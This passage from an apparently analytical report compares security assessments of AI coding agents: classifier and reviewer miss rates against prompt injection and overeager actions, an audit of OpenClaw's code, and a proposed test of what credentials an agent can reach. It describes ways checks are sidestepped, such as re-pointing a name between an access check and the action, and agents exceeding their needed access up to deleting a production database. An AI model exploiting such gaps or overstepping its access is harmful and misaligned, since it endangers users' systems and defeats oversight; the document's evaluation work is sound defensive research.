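In its security plans, OpenClaw describes a similar mismatch. Its software used to check a web address before fetching the page, but the name in an address can point to a different machine by the time of the fetch. An address that looked public could then lead to an internal service. OpenClaw moved the check closer to the outgoing connection so that the check applies to the connection the agent actually makes.

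According to an advisory listed in the NixOS security tracker, OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.5 could let a less trusted caller do more than an approval covered, because two parts of the system were running with different settings.

#### What the audit leaves open

ClawBeat reports that OpenClaw fixed all "actionable" issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. There may be other findings that OpenClaw decided not to act on, and the summary doesn't mention Trail of Bits checking the fixes afterward. Such a check would be worthwhile, given that Anthropic needed several attempts to fix Claude Code after Novee's tests.

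The audit is only partly independent. Trail of Bits is a separate company with its own reputation to protect, but OpenAI runs the program, and OpenClaw uses OpenAI's Codex harness by default when it runs OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has an interest in OpenClaw appearing secure, but also a practical reason to want its faults found.

An audit of the code also doesn't show whether the default settings are safe. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, says that OpenClaw's new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default and that its store for secrets isn't encrypted.

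### How the disclosures compare

| Assessment | Scope and method | Tester | Failures reported | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March | Classifier; real and synthetic actions | Anthropic | 17% of real overeager actions missed | Later tests used different cases |
| Trajectory Labs | Whole agent; 72 injection scenarios | Outside firm, commissioned by Anthropic | None for Claude in auto mode; 5.83% for Codex in Auto-review | None reported |
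| Apollo Research | Classifier; attacks added to real sessions | Outside firm, working with Anthropic | 12% missed, then 7% | Yes, including unseen attacks |
| OpenAI, April | Reviewer; real approvals and synthetic attacks | OpenAI | 9.7% of overeager cases missed; some misleading requests approved | None reported in April |
| Trail of Bits | OpenClaw's code; AI search with human review | Outside firm, in an OpenAI program | 24 vulnerabilities | Repairs reported, but no retest |

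Less independent disclosures are sometimes more useful. Anthropic tested its own classifier in March, but it published the miss rate on real mistakes, which customers can use to plan. Trajectory Labs was an outside tester and used hidden scenarios, but Anthropic paid for the comparison and published a result in which its own product won. The result could still be correct, but readers have reason to ask whether Anthropic would have published a loss and whether OpenAI would have chosen the same scenarios.

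Apollo's work has the best method for checking a fix, because the testers kept some attacks hidden and counted new misses as well as old ones. It would be more convincing if it reported the number of attacks and gave separate results for each set.

Cursor, Google and GitHub have each provided information that customers need, but none of it gives a failure rate that can be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Cursor reports how often its classifier blocks actions and interrupts users, which measures inconvenience more than safety. Google's security advisory for Gemini CLI covers one fault, found by an outside researcher, and its fix. GitHub's reply to Adversa explains what GitHub considers the user's responsibility.

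A company could choose settings using NCC Group's more independent comparison, compare models using a benchmark, and then use an audit to find faults in the surrounding software.

### What an assessment of reach should state

An attack success rate of 0% or 5.83% does not measure how much damage a successful attack could do, which depends on the agent's access.

An assessment of reach should therefore describe a particular agent doing a particular task. For the coding agent on the developer's laptop, it might look like this:

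| What to state | Entry for the laptop |
| --- | --- |
| Version and settings | Product, model, operating system, approval mode and sandbox settings |
| Task | Fix one failing test |
| Identity and credentials | The developer's login, an organization-wide token and a key in a local file |
| Reachable access | 42 remote resources, including the production database |
| Needed access | One repository |
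| Excess reach | 41 resources, including the production database |
| Enforcement | The code-hosting site enforces the token's scope; nothing stops the agent from reading the key |
| Sub-agents | Same access as the main agent |
| Revocation | The last call succeeded 55 minutes after the developer withdrew access |
| Worst outcome before an independent decision | Deletion of the production database |

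The entries on sub-agents and revocation are invented, but a tester could measure both. For each resource, the assessment should also specify whether the agent can read, change or administer it, and whether the number of actions is limited.

A tester can make most of these measurements without getting the model to misbehave, by running an ordinary script with the agent's permissions that tries to open each file or contact each service. If the code-hosting site accepts the agent's token for an unrelated repository, that single request proves the agent can reach it. One request is enough because a token's scope is usually the same on every attempt, whereas an attack benchmark needs hundreds of varied attempts to put a useful limit on the probability that an attack succeeds.

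The OpenClaw findings suggest four further tests. The first is to have a sub-agent attempt an action the user isn't permitted to take. The second is to request a blocked resource under every name the system accepts. The third is to change what a name points to between the access check and the action. The fourth is to revoke access during a long task and record the time of the last successful call. Testers could also use fake secrets, like those in CodeIPI, to look for leaks without risking real ones.

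Vendors can't publish what an agent could reach on each customer's machine, because they don't know which credentials the customer has. But they control the default settings, so a vendor could publish results for a standard laptop with a known set of fake credentials, in each approval mode and on each operating system. It could also release the script so that customers can run the test on their own machines. Most of the test needs no calls to a model, so the vendor could repeat it cheaply with every new version.

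A script can only try the paths its author thought of. It would have found the key in the local file if its author had included that check, but it might miss a deployment service that accepts commands from an unexpected place. The reachable set it produces is therefore a minimum. Code audits and attacks by skilled people can find more paths, and each one should be added to the script for the next version.
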